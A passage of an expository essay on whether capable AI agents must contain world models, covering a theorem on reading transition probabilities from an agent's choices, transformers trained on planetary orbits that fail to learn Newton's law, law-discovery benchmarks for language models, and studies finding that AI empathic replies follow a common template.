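For the gate, with p = 0.7, if an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) on all goals up to depth 101, its policy must determine the probability to within 0.07. Depth matters more than reliability. If an agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 10,001, its policy determines the probability to within about 0.02.

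### Reading a probability from choices

The proof is a method for extracting the probability by giving the agent goals and watching its first action. Start with the gate open and offer this choice:

- push first, and then, over ten later attempts to push the closed gate open, succeed at most k times
- pull first, and then, over ten such attempts, succeed more than k times

The first action changes nothing about the ten attempts, but it commits the agent to one of the alternatives. After that the agent just closes the gate whenever it opens and pushes again, and luck decides how often the gate opens. The only decision that matters is the first one, and making it well requires information about how often pushing works. The best chances follow from the binomial distribution:

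| k | At most k openings in ten | More than k openings in ten | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Pull |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Pull |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Push |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Push |

A perfect agent switches from pull to push at k = 7. The method subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The observer does not need to see the gate move. Ten attempts correspond to a goal depth of 21, because each attempt uses two sub-goals and the first action uses one.

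If the agent is imperfect, its switching point is less certain. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take the worse alternative whenever its chance is at least half that of the better one. This happens at k = 6 and k = 7, so the switch could come at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate from 0.55 to 0.75. At k = 5 the agent must choose the better alternative. An agent that acted as if pushing worked half the time would switch there and succeed 15 percent of the time where 85 percent was possible, which breaks the bound. A policy that implies a badly wrong probability must fail at some goal, and the proof shows which one.

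Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They let agents explore at random for 500 to 10,000 steps, then extracted the probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals built from up to 50 attempts, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the method can recover a model that is there. The claim that agents of other designs would have one rests on the proof.

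### One-step goals and single goals

The theorem gives no useful bound for goals of depth one, and Richens and colleagues proved that no other method could do better. They considered a myopic agent, which chooses perfectly when the goal concerns only the next state. Suppose this agent pushes a closed gate so that it will be open at the next step. An observer can conclude that pushing is at least as likely to open the gate as pulling, but can't tell how likely pushing is to work. The agent needs to know only which action is best, so it could make the same choice even if pushing worked once in a thousand tries.

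An agent with a single long-term goal lies in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns from seeing the best policy for one fixed reward, if all environments were equally likely beforehand:

information in bits = number of states × log₂(number of actions)

For an environment the size of those in the experiments, with 20 states and five actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities. The policy records which action is best in each state and almost nothing about those probabilities. The theorem therefore depends on the variety of goals, because a system that does one thing very well may carry very little information about its world.

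### Agents that see less or act at random

The original proof covers only agents that fully observe their environment and never act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both restrictions and uses simpler goals.

If an agent acts partly at random, its failure rate must be below one half for an observer to learn about the gate from its choices. An agent that flips a fair coin to decide whether to push or pull first succeeds half the time whatever the value of k, because the chances of the two alternatives always add up to 1. It therefore satisfies the bound at δ = 0.5, but its choices carry no information about the gate. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better alternative whenever the difference is large enough, so an observer can again find the switching point.

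The goal "at most five openings in ten attempts" covers 638 different sequences of events and could reasonably seem odd. Cifuentes uses simpler goals that offer only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. If each push has a 0.7 probability of opening the gate, an agent might have to choose between opening it on three pushes in a row and failing to open it on one. The chances are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3, so a perfect agent picks the three openings. If the run has to be four openings long, its chance falls to 0.240 and the agent switches. Those two choices place the probability of opening the gate on each push between 0.68 and 0.72. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a product of contrived goals, though few real tasks consist of repeatedly pushing the same gate.

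The result about partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It holds even if the agent's observations are identical in every state, because Cifuentes still defines the goals by the true states. The best strategy is then to choose the first action well and move at random afterwards. The agent may reach its goal without being able to detect that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were defined only by what the agent can observe, an agent whose observations never changed could perform perfectly without any knowledge of the underlying world.

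Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, studied agents that are tested on what they will observe. An observer may be unable to recover the hidden states, since different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, but good performance still requires memory. If two histories lead to clearly different predictions, and the tests depend on the difference, the agent must distinguish the histories internally. For example, if Ben writes "Fine" both after a third cancelled dinner and after an offer of coffee, an agent that reliably predicts what he will write next must retain something that separates the two cases. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

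Nayebi also replaced the demand that an agent do well at every goal with a limit on its average shortfall. This makes the theorem more relevant to real systems, because Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that the original demand eventually fails for a broad class of imperfect agents, those whose actions depend only on the current state and the goal. Whatever failure rate below 1 is allowed, these agents exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. Small flaws can compound, so an agent that loses 1 percent of its chance of success at each of a hundred steps ends with about 37 percent of the best possible success rate. Richens and colleagues had noted that, at any fixed failure rate, the extracted model becomes as accurate as one likes when the goals are deep enough, but these imperfect agents exceed the fixed rate before the goals get that deep.

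Lu and colleagues therefore certify an agent's model one transition at a time. If the agent does well on the goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices must imply an accurate probability for that transition. If it does not, its choices guarantee nothing about that probability. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door, but often went round in circles when it had to use the pen and paper. The examiner must already know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, which is feasible in a simulated maze but much harder for conversations with grieving people.

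### What kind of model the theorem guarantees

If the agent's actions are interventions, the extracted model is a causal model, because it gives the probability of each outcome if the agent takes a given action. But it leaves some causal questions open. Richens and colleagues note that it may not determine which of two features of the same state causes the other. Nayebi proves that it does not in general determine what would have happened under a different action. For example, even if we knew exactly how often flowers calm offended friends, we couldn't tell from that whether Ben, who calmed down after getting flowers, would have calmed down without them.

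Saying that an agent "contains" a model is also a weaker claim here than it sounds. Suppose an agent is just a list with one entry for each k from 0 to 9, "pull" for the first seven and "push" for the rest, plus a rule to close the gate and push again. It passes every test in the ten-attempt example. An observer can work out the estimate 0.65 from the list, but 0.65 appears nowhere in it, and no part of the agent uses that number in a calculation. Like Blockhead, this agent is a lookup table. The proof does not need to rule out such tables, because a table that passes all the tests counts as containing a model. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, but they do not claim that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

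So the theorem implies that the system must contain certain information, but leaves the form of that information open. Concluding that the system has a compact internal model takes a further argument, which isn't part of the theorem and rests on the same point about storage that makes Blockhead impossible to build. The number of possible goals grows explosively with depth, while the probabilities stay the same, so a system with limited memory would probably have to store something like the probabilities and work out its choices from them.

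A chatbot that writes one convincing condolence to a grieving woman falls far short of the theorem's conditions. Her state of mind would be the state and the reply would be the action, so a single good reply is success at one goal of depth one, where the theorem guarantees nothing. The chatbot can't see her state of mind, and it can't return her to the same state for another attempt, as the proof requires, because she remembers the first. An agent would come much closer to the conditions if it could lead many different people through long sequences of chosen states of mind, and do so nearly as well as possible, rather than just write a good reply on most days.

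Even under those conditions, the guarantee is weakest for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore treat the event as impossible and still meet the bound. A bereaved daughter who mostly feels relief may be a case of this kind, because her message is unusual enough that a system could do very well overall without containing anything that fits her.

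The definition of a world model is also much looser than that of a theory. Any list of transition probabilities qualifies if it is accurate enough, no matter how long it is. For example, a table that gave a planet's next position and velocity for every current position and velocity would qualify. It would describe the orbit but not include the law of gravity, so researchers who trained networks on orbits tested for the law separately.

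## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the law of gravity

Planetary motion is a useful test case because physicists know the theory behind it, and astronomers predicted the planets' positions well for most of a century before that theory existed.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Johannes Kepler described the shape and timing of orbits. Each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and planets further out take longer to go round. If T is the length of a planet's year in Earth years, and a is half the long axis of its ellipse in astronomical units (the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), then

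T² = a³

For Mars, a is 1.52, which gives a year of 1.87 Earth years. Isaac Newton's law concerns the cause of the motion. Two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r attract each other with a force

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

Suppose a star has four times the Sun's mass, and a planet circles it at the Earth's distance from the Sun. The star's pull on each kilogram of the planet is GM/r², where M is the mass of the star, and holding a planet in a circle at speed v takes v²/r. Setting these equal gives

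v = √(GM / r)

If a star has four times the Sun's mass, a planet orbiting it at Earth's distance from the Sun moves twice as fast as Earth, so its year lasts six months. Kepler's rule doesn't include the star's mass, so applying it as it fits our solar system would give a full year. An astronomer who had only Kepler's rule would need to time one of the star's planets before predicting the others.

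Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of a single orbit contain the same information. In a plane, Kepler's takes five numbers: the size, elongation and direction of the ellipse, the length of the year and the planet's place on the ellipse at some moment. Newton's also takes five: two for the planet's position, two for its velocity and one for the star's pull. Either set can be calculated from the other, so neither predicts the orbit better. Newton's law predicts better only when something else pulls on the planet. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate Neptune's position from the way Uranus strayed from its expected path.

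### A transformer trained on ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star of 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and recorded the bodies' positions either weekly or every six months. To save computation they left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and fitted Kepler's description perfectly.

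The researchers then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions, the way engineers train a language model to predict the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that the predictions accounted for all the variation in the true values. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousand times smaller than the error from predicting that each planet would stay where it was.

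To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it briefly on a new task) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points along the orbits of our eight planets, and the network predicted the force poorly at the other points.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the network predicted only the strength of the force. The researchers then ran a symbolic regression on five random samples of the network's predictions. This method searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

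| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁ × m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. The formulas for samples 2 and 5 always give a value between 0.54 and 1, so the force could never double, whereas the true force falls a hundredfold when a planet moves ten times further out.

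Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, that the network had no simple law of force. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. If those predictions had followed a single simple law, even a wrong one, the search should have found much the same formula each time. But when predictions follow no short formula, the best fit can change a great deal from sample to sample, so finding five different formulas doesn't show that the network had five laws.

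A planet's mass affects the force on it but not its path around a much heavier star, so the network could not have learned the planets' masses from their positions, which may also make the test seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by supplying two true force values from each system in the test, after which only the distance varied. They also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths do depend on the masses. This time the formula was m₁ / eʳ, which is simpler but still wrong. The search itself works, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers gave the true masses and positions to a very simple predictor.

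### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that depend on the state of a solar system. Vafa and colleagues wanted a test that would cover many such quantities and would also work outside physics. Their inductive bias probe examines what kind of rule a network adopts when it has to generalise from a few examples. A network that has learned the states of a domain should adopt rules that depend on those states. The probe has five steps:

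1. Choose a world model to test for, which assigns every input to a state.
2. Make up many small datasets. In each one, give every state a random output, 0 or 1, so that inputs in the same state always get the same output.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Collect each copy's predictions for inputs that were not in its dataset.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

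No single answer is correct for the new inputs, because a small dataset leaves many rules open. The probe therefore doesn't score accuracy. It has two measures:

respecting state = share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction

distinguishing state = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get the same prediction

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes Vafa's example of a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. The listener hears only the calls, and the state is the pad the frog is on. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1 and makes one of four sequences of calls, two of which end on one pad and two on another. The table shows invented predictions from four copies of each of two networks.

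| Calls | Pad | Network A, copies 1 to 4 | Network B, copies 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| right, stay | 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| stay | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| right, left | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

Network A's predictions depend on the pad. Two same-state pairs and four copies give eight comparisons, and the predictions match in all eight, so A scores 1 for respecting state. The four different-state pairs give 16 comparisons, and the predictions match in eight, so A scores 0.5 for distinguishing state. A network tracking the pads can't do better here, because two pads with random outputs get the same output half the time.

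Network B's predictions depend on a surface regularity, whether the last call was "stay". They match in four of the eight same-state comparisons, for a score of 0.5 on respecting state, and differ in four of the 16 different-state comparisons, for a score of 0.25 on distinguishing state. Both measures are necessary because a network that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on the first but 0 on the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

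Orbital states are continuous, so the researchers compared the transformer with a reference predictor that had access to the true state. The transformer did badly, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on five types of network in two other domains. One was the row of two to five lily pads, which they call a lattice. The other was the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and turning over their opponent's. In Othello, the networks received only the list of moves, and the state was the resulting board. After pretraining, the networks' top prediction was a legal move every time on the lattice and more than 99 percent of the time in Othello.

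| Network | Lattice of 5: respecting | Lattice of 5: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Scores were high on lattices with two or three positions and fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, the networks tended to merge boards that had the same legal next moves. They scored between 0.46 and 0.55 at distinguishing such boards, and between 0.61 and 0.80 at distinguishing boards whose legal moves differed. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often put discs in the wrong places but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks had been pretrained only to give a legal next move, so these results are roughly what one would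 expect if networks learn the distinctions they need for their training task.

Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better probe scores were better at learning new tasks. They fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which colour had more discs, whether black had more in the top half of the board than the bottom, and whether black had more along the edges. They combined the two probe scores into one ratio:

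respecting state / (1 − distinguishing state)

The ratio's correlations with performance on the new tasks ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, but the researchers published these figures without their signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from their published scores, for five pretrained networks and five that started from random parameters, gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with worse performance. The score for respecting state correlates with accuracy at about +0.5 to +0.8, which supports the researchers' conclusion, but the score for distinguishing state correlates at about −0.7.

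The probe may miss some of what a network has learned. Pretraining the transformer on Othello left its score for respecting state almost unchanged and lowered its score for distinguishing state from 0.84 to 0.62, yet raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75 to 96 percent. The transformer had evidently learned something about the board that helped with a new task. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned nothing useful about a domain. The evidence from orbits is stronger because that network also failed when the researchers tested it directly on predicting the force.

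### How a change of design produced the force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit transformer's failure to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, like a word. Each token started as a list of 768 random numbers, which held no information about which bins were close together, so the network had to learn this from the data.

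It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of each token's 768 numbers that would give its true coordinate, and the best one had an R² of 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network without an accurate map of space can't calculate distances accurately, and Newton's law depends on distance. In small experiments with a simple wave, using fewer bins improved the map far more than making the token lists longer. Their fitted curve implies that doubling the number of bins requires a little over twice as much data to keep the map equally good.

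The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because the network uses its own earlier predictions as input when it predicts a long orbit, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data they tried.

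The improved network still didn't represent the force well. Liu and colleagues gave it the past 100 positions, then used linear fits to test which quantities they could recover from its internal activity. They recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. They call this a Keplerian model because the network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve.

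They then shortened the attention window, the stretch of past positions the network can use, to two. This reversed the result. The fit for the force rose to about 0.999 and the fit for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. A standard formula for simulating motion in short steps shows why:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The rest depends on the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With only two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse to a long history of positions, so it has to compute how strongly the planet is being pulled.

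Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. In the earlier simulations the stars' masses varied, so a network would need at least a third position to infer the strength of a star's pull. The evidence from Liu and colleagues consists of linear fits, which show that a network contains a quantity but not that it uses it. They expect a Newtonian network to perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

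### When the law was worth learning

The network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately than the one with the short window, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. Engineers who cared only about prediction would therefore have chosen the long-window network, which was Keplerian. Predicting orbits, the task the networks were trained on, did not require the law of gravity. The law mattered only when researchers asked a new question, such as how strong the force was.

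Whether a network represented the force depended on choices its builders made before training. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* says the right model is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions, but a few experiments on simulated planets cannot establish that. The summary also calls the assumptions simple and general. Smooth space and tolerance of noise are general, but a window of exactly two positions is more specific. Liu and colleagues chose it because they already knew that, in Newton's mechanics, a planet's present position and velocity determine its later motion. Builders without that theory would have had little reason to try a two-position window, since it made the predictions worse.

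Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues started with more built-in knowledge. Their network already contained Newton's laws of motion, and they used it to recover the law of gravity from orbits.

### Language models that have read Newton

The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates. Language models train on textbooks that state Newton's law, explain it and apply it in thousands of worked problems. Because language models don't have to discover the law from orbits, the transformer's failure to do so is no evidence that they lack it.

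A model that has a law available may not apply it unless prompted. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing forces. They labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models are now old, so it provides little evidence about current ones.

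Researchers now test newer models on altered laws, which the models can't simply recall. In one such law, gravity weakens with the 1.5 power of distance instead of the square. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added new terms to published formulas and let models run simulated experiments to find them. A score of 50 means that a model recovered only the published form, and 100 means that it recovered the whole altered law. GPT-6 averaged 72, up from 58 for GPT-5.5.

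*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test that required the exact formula. Given four observations, GPT-6 Astra recovered 67 percent of a set of classical laws in their original form and none of the altered versions. Prediction was easier than finding the formula. On altered laws from recent papers, the model found the exact formula in 10 percent of attempts with four observations, and its predictions were within the permitted error in 65 percent of attempts with eight. Zhao and colleagues observe that powerful models tend to fit polynomials, flexible curves that can match the data closely without having the form of the law.

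*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between models when it asked them to work out the physics of 22 invented worlds. It scored both their predictions of how particles would move and their written explanations. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations and solved more of the worlds. With more rounds of experiments, GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving while its explanations hardly did. The paper interprets this as a tendency to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

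## Empathic replies that follow a template

Researchers who trained networks on orbits could compare the results with Newton's law. Consolation has no comparable law, so psychologists who study AI empathy have mostly asked people to rate the replies. Recently some have also analysed what the replies consist of.

### Ratings of compassion

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants in total. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four. Participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each followed by one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person. They rated how well each reply reflected the writer's emotional state and how compassionate and impersonal it was. The researchers averaged the three ratings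 into a compassion score from 1 to 5.

| Experiment | Authors of the human replies | Did raters know the source? | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The five most compassionate of ten members of the public | No | 4.08 | 3.50 |
| 2 | The same five | Half of them did | 4.06 | 3.60 |
| 3 | Five crisis-line volunteers | Half of them did | 4.08 | 3.47 |
| 4 | Crisis-line volunteers | Yes | 3.91 | 3.41 |

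In the third experiment, GPT-4 outscored the crisis responders by 0.83 points when raters didn't know who had written each reply, and by 0.38 when they did. Its lead was also larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

Only five people wrote each set of human replies, and the crisis responders normally help people by telephone, so the experiments don't show that GPT-4 would do their usual job better than they do. But the result is typical. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review from 2026, covers eight studies that measured empathy. AI answers generally scored at least as high as physicians' answers, though one study found no significant difference. In another, clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, against 5 percent of the physicians'.

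In their fourth experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues also asked participants how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, which accounted for part of its lead in compassion. The questions about understanding included whether the reply paraphrased the experience. Researchers can check the text for a paraphrase without asking anyone how the reply felt.

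### Ten tactics

*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an empathic reply can do into ten tactics. The examples here are invented replies to someone who has failed a driving test.

| Tactic | Example | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | "Oh no, I'm so sorry." | X |
| Validation | "Anyone would be upset." | V |
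| Paraphrasing | "So you failed on the very last turn." | P |
| Empowerment | "You'll get there." | E |
| Reappraisal | "At least you know the route now." | R |
| Advice | "Book another test soon." | A |
| Information | "You can retake it after ten working days." | I |
| Questioning | "What happened at the roundabout?" | none |
| Self-disclosure | "I failed mine twice." | none |
| Assistance | "I can take you out to practise." | none |

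In the first study, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts, and three language models wrote 303. Three raters marked which phrases served which tactic, counting consecutive uses of the same tactic as one. On a sample of 100 replies, their agreement was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One rater then coded the rest. Each reply became a string of letters, such as XPVAI, in which each letter stands for a tactic.

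The second study used 1,000 other posts. The human replies were the top-voted comments of at least 100 words, and three newer models wrote 2,962 replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded these replies. When the researchers checked it against the human coding from the first study, it was good at spotting offers of help and much worse at spotting reappraisal. Together, the two studies cover 3,265 replies by six models and 1,290 by people.

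The models wrote to a pattern, which the researchers expressed as a template:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A question mark means the item is optional. Square brackets enclose a set of tactics, and a plus sign means one or more tactics from the set, in any order. A typical reply might open with "I'm sorry", paraphrase and validate, add encouragement, and then alternate between practical suggestions and reassurance. Shorter replies also fit the template if they end where one of the later blocks ends.

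| Writers | Replies that fit the template | Average share of a fitting reply that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, first study | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| Three newer models, second study | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| People with psychology training | 40% | 82% |
| Reddit commenters | 6% | 90% |

The researchers built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is a fairer test of it. The researchers suggest that people like AI replies because the models have learned a popular template and use it consistently.

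### How strict the template is

After the opening, a reply can use the seven lettered tactics in any order and still fit the template, because any sequence of them can be divided into alternating blocks. One kind of block contains advice, information and paraphrasing, and the other contains validation, emotional expression, empowerment and reappraisal. After the opening, a reply fails to fit only if it asks a question, tells a personal story or offers help before the last block. This flexibility largely explains the high coverage figures, and it is why they are just as high for the human replies that fit.

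Most of the difference between people and models is in the opening. Only 12 percent of the Reddit comments followed it, compared with 62 to 88 percent of the newer models' replies. Self-disclosure is probably a large part of the reason. It appeared in 68 percent of the Reddit comments and in none of the replies by the first three models, perhaps because a chatbot would be lying if it claimed, for example, to have failed a driving test. Some of the difference in form may also come from the roles assigned in the first study, where the researchers asked people to write as a close friend and the models to write as a peer supporter.

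The studies also don't show that the template causes the high ratings. A separate group of 500 people rated the first study's replies for empathy, and the models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for people's. But models and people differ in many ways besides their use of the template. To test the explanation, researchers would have to rearrange the tactics in a reply while keeping its content the same, and see whether the ratings fell.

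### Filling in the template

Suppose Priya writes that her sister got married on Saturday without inviting her, that she found out from a photo her cousin posted, and that everyone keeps telling her to let it go. A reply in the models' style might run like this:

| Part of the reply | Tactic | Facts about Priya that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry." | Emotional expression | Only that something bad has happened |
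| "You learned from your cousin's photo that your sister had married without you," | Paraphrasing | The wedding, the photo and who is who |
| "and it makes sense that this hurts." | Validation | Only that she is hurt |
| "You could ask your sister why she didn't invite you." | Advice | Who left her out, and of what |
| "Putting feelings into words often makes them easier to handle." | Information | None |
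| "Things may look different in a few months." | Reappraisal | None |
| "Be gentle with yourself this week." | Advice | None |

The string is XPVAIRA, which fits the template. Five of the seven parts could be sent to almost anyone with bad news, such as the loss of a job or a dog. The paraphrase needs facts, but they are all in Priya's message. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA was already repeating people's statements back to them in 1966, mostly by matching keywords and swapping pronouns.

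If the first piece of advice were "You could try to let it go" instead, the string of letters would stay the same, because this is still advice, and the reply would fit the template just as well. But it is exactly what Priya is tired of hearing. A reply can therefore fit the template whether it takes account of her complaint or repeats what she complained about. A model that reliably avoids the second kind of reply must be using something besides the template, whether a representation of how she feels or a more detailed regularity about people who say "everyone keeps telling me".

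A shared template does not show that the writer chose the content without understanding. Doctors learn set steps for breaking bad news, but that does not mean they don't know what the news means. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* notes that AI replies resemble what counselling programmes teach. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn against comparing the models to an automated voicemail message, because the replies refer back to what the person wrote. However, they argue that using one template in every situation implies some insensitivity to context. That is a fair criticism of the order of tactics, but a fixed order is little evidence that the content is insensitive to context.

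The template does make high ratings weaker evidence of understanding. If most of a well-liked reply would suit almost anyone, a system can earn a good score while getting only a few things right about the person. Whether a given model also represents the person's feelings depends on its internal activity. Researchers have looked there for emotion vectors, which are directions in that activity that correspond to emotion concepts.

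The Association for Psychological Science reports another explanation, from the psychologist Mark Thornton. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of hundreds of guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth, because individual errors cancelled out. Thornton thinks language models do something similar with human consolation, and so need no special powers to succeed at it. This is a plausible explanation of why AI replies are rarely clumsy. But Galton's crowd was all judging the same ox, while people write consolation for many different situations, and an average of it all would not mention a wedding or a sister. To console Priya, a model has to draw on what people wrote in situations like hers, and a model that goes only by the word "wedding" will draw on congratulations.

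### Recognising an emotion and expressing one

If a model had to understand emotions to write about them well, the models best at recognising emotions should also be best at expressing them. *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026) measured the two abilities separately in five models.

The researchers used transcripts of YouTube monologues, such as book and film reviews, which experts had labelled with one of seven emotions. They tested recognition by asking each model to name the emotion, and expression by having it remove the emotion from a transcript and then rewrite the result to convey a stated emotion. Five people judged which emotion each rewritten text conveyed. Each model also had to name the emotions that people had seen in its rewritten texts, which gave a second recognition score.

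Across the five models, the two recognition scores correlated at 0.96 with each other but at only about 0.70 with expression. Jafari and colleagues conclude that a test of recognition is a poor guide to how well a model expresses emotion.

The evidence for this is thin. With only five models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.98, so the true value could be as high as the correlation between the two recognition scores. The gap also depends on how the researchers scored mistakes. Their main scoring penalises confusing joy with contentment less than confusing joy with disgust, but they also published ordinary scores that treat all mistakes alike. Recalculating from those gives correlations of 0.85 and 0.91 between expression and the two recognition scores, not far below the 0.94 between the recognition scores.

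One pair of models does show a small reversal. Llama 3.1 8B was worse than GPT-4o-mini at recognising emotions in the original transcripts (0.29 against 0.34) but better at expressing them (0.65 against 0.60). Even a large reversal would be weak evidence about empathy, because the researchers told the models which emotion to express, whereas a model replying to Priya has to work out what she feels from what she wrote.

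*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared models' guesses with the emotions that writers reported feeling. The models often had trouble matching them and sometimes missed cues in the context. If models can make these mistakes and still write replies that strangers admire, then a model can get high ratings from strangers, who don't know what the writer felt either, without identifying the writer's feelings correctly.

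### Models as judges of empathy

A system could also show understanding by telling good support from bad in other people's conversations. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested this on 200 text conversations in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three experts, three language models and a crowd of laypeople answered 21 questions about the support, drawn from three existing ways of assessing empathy and one the researchers introduced.

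The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The median was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. So the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another.

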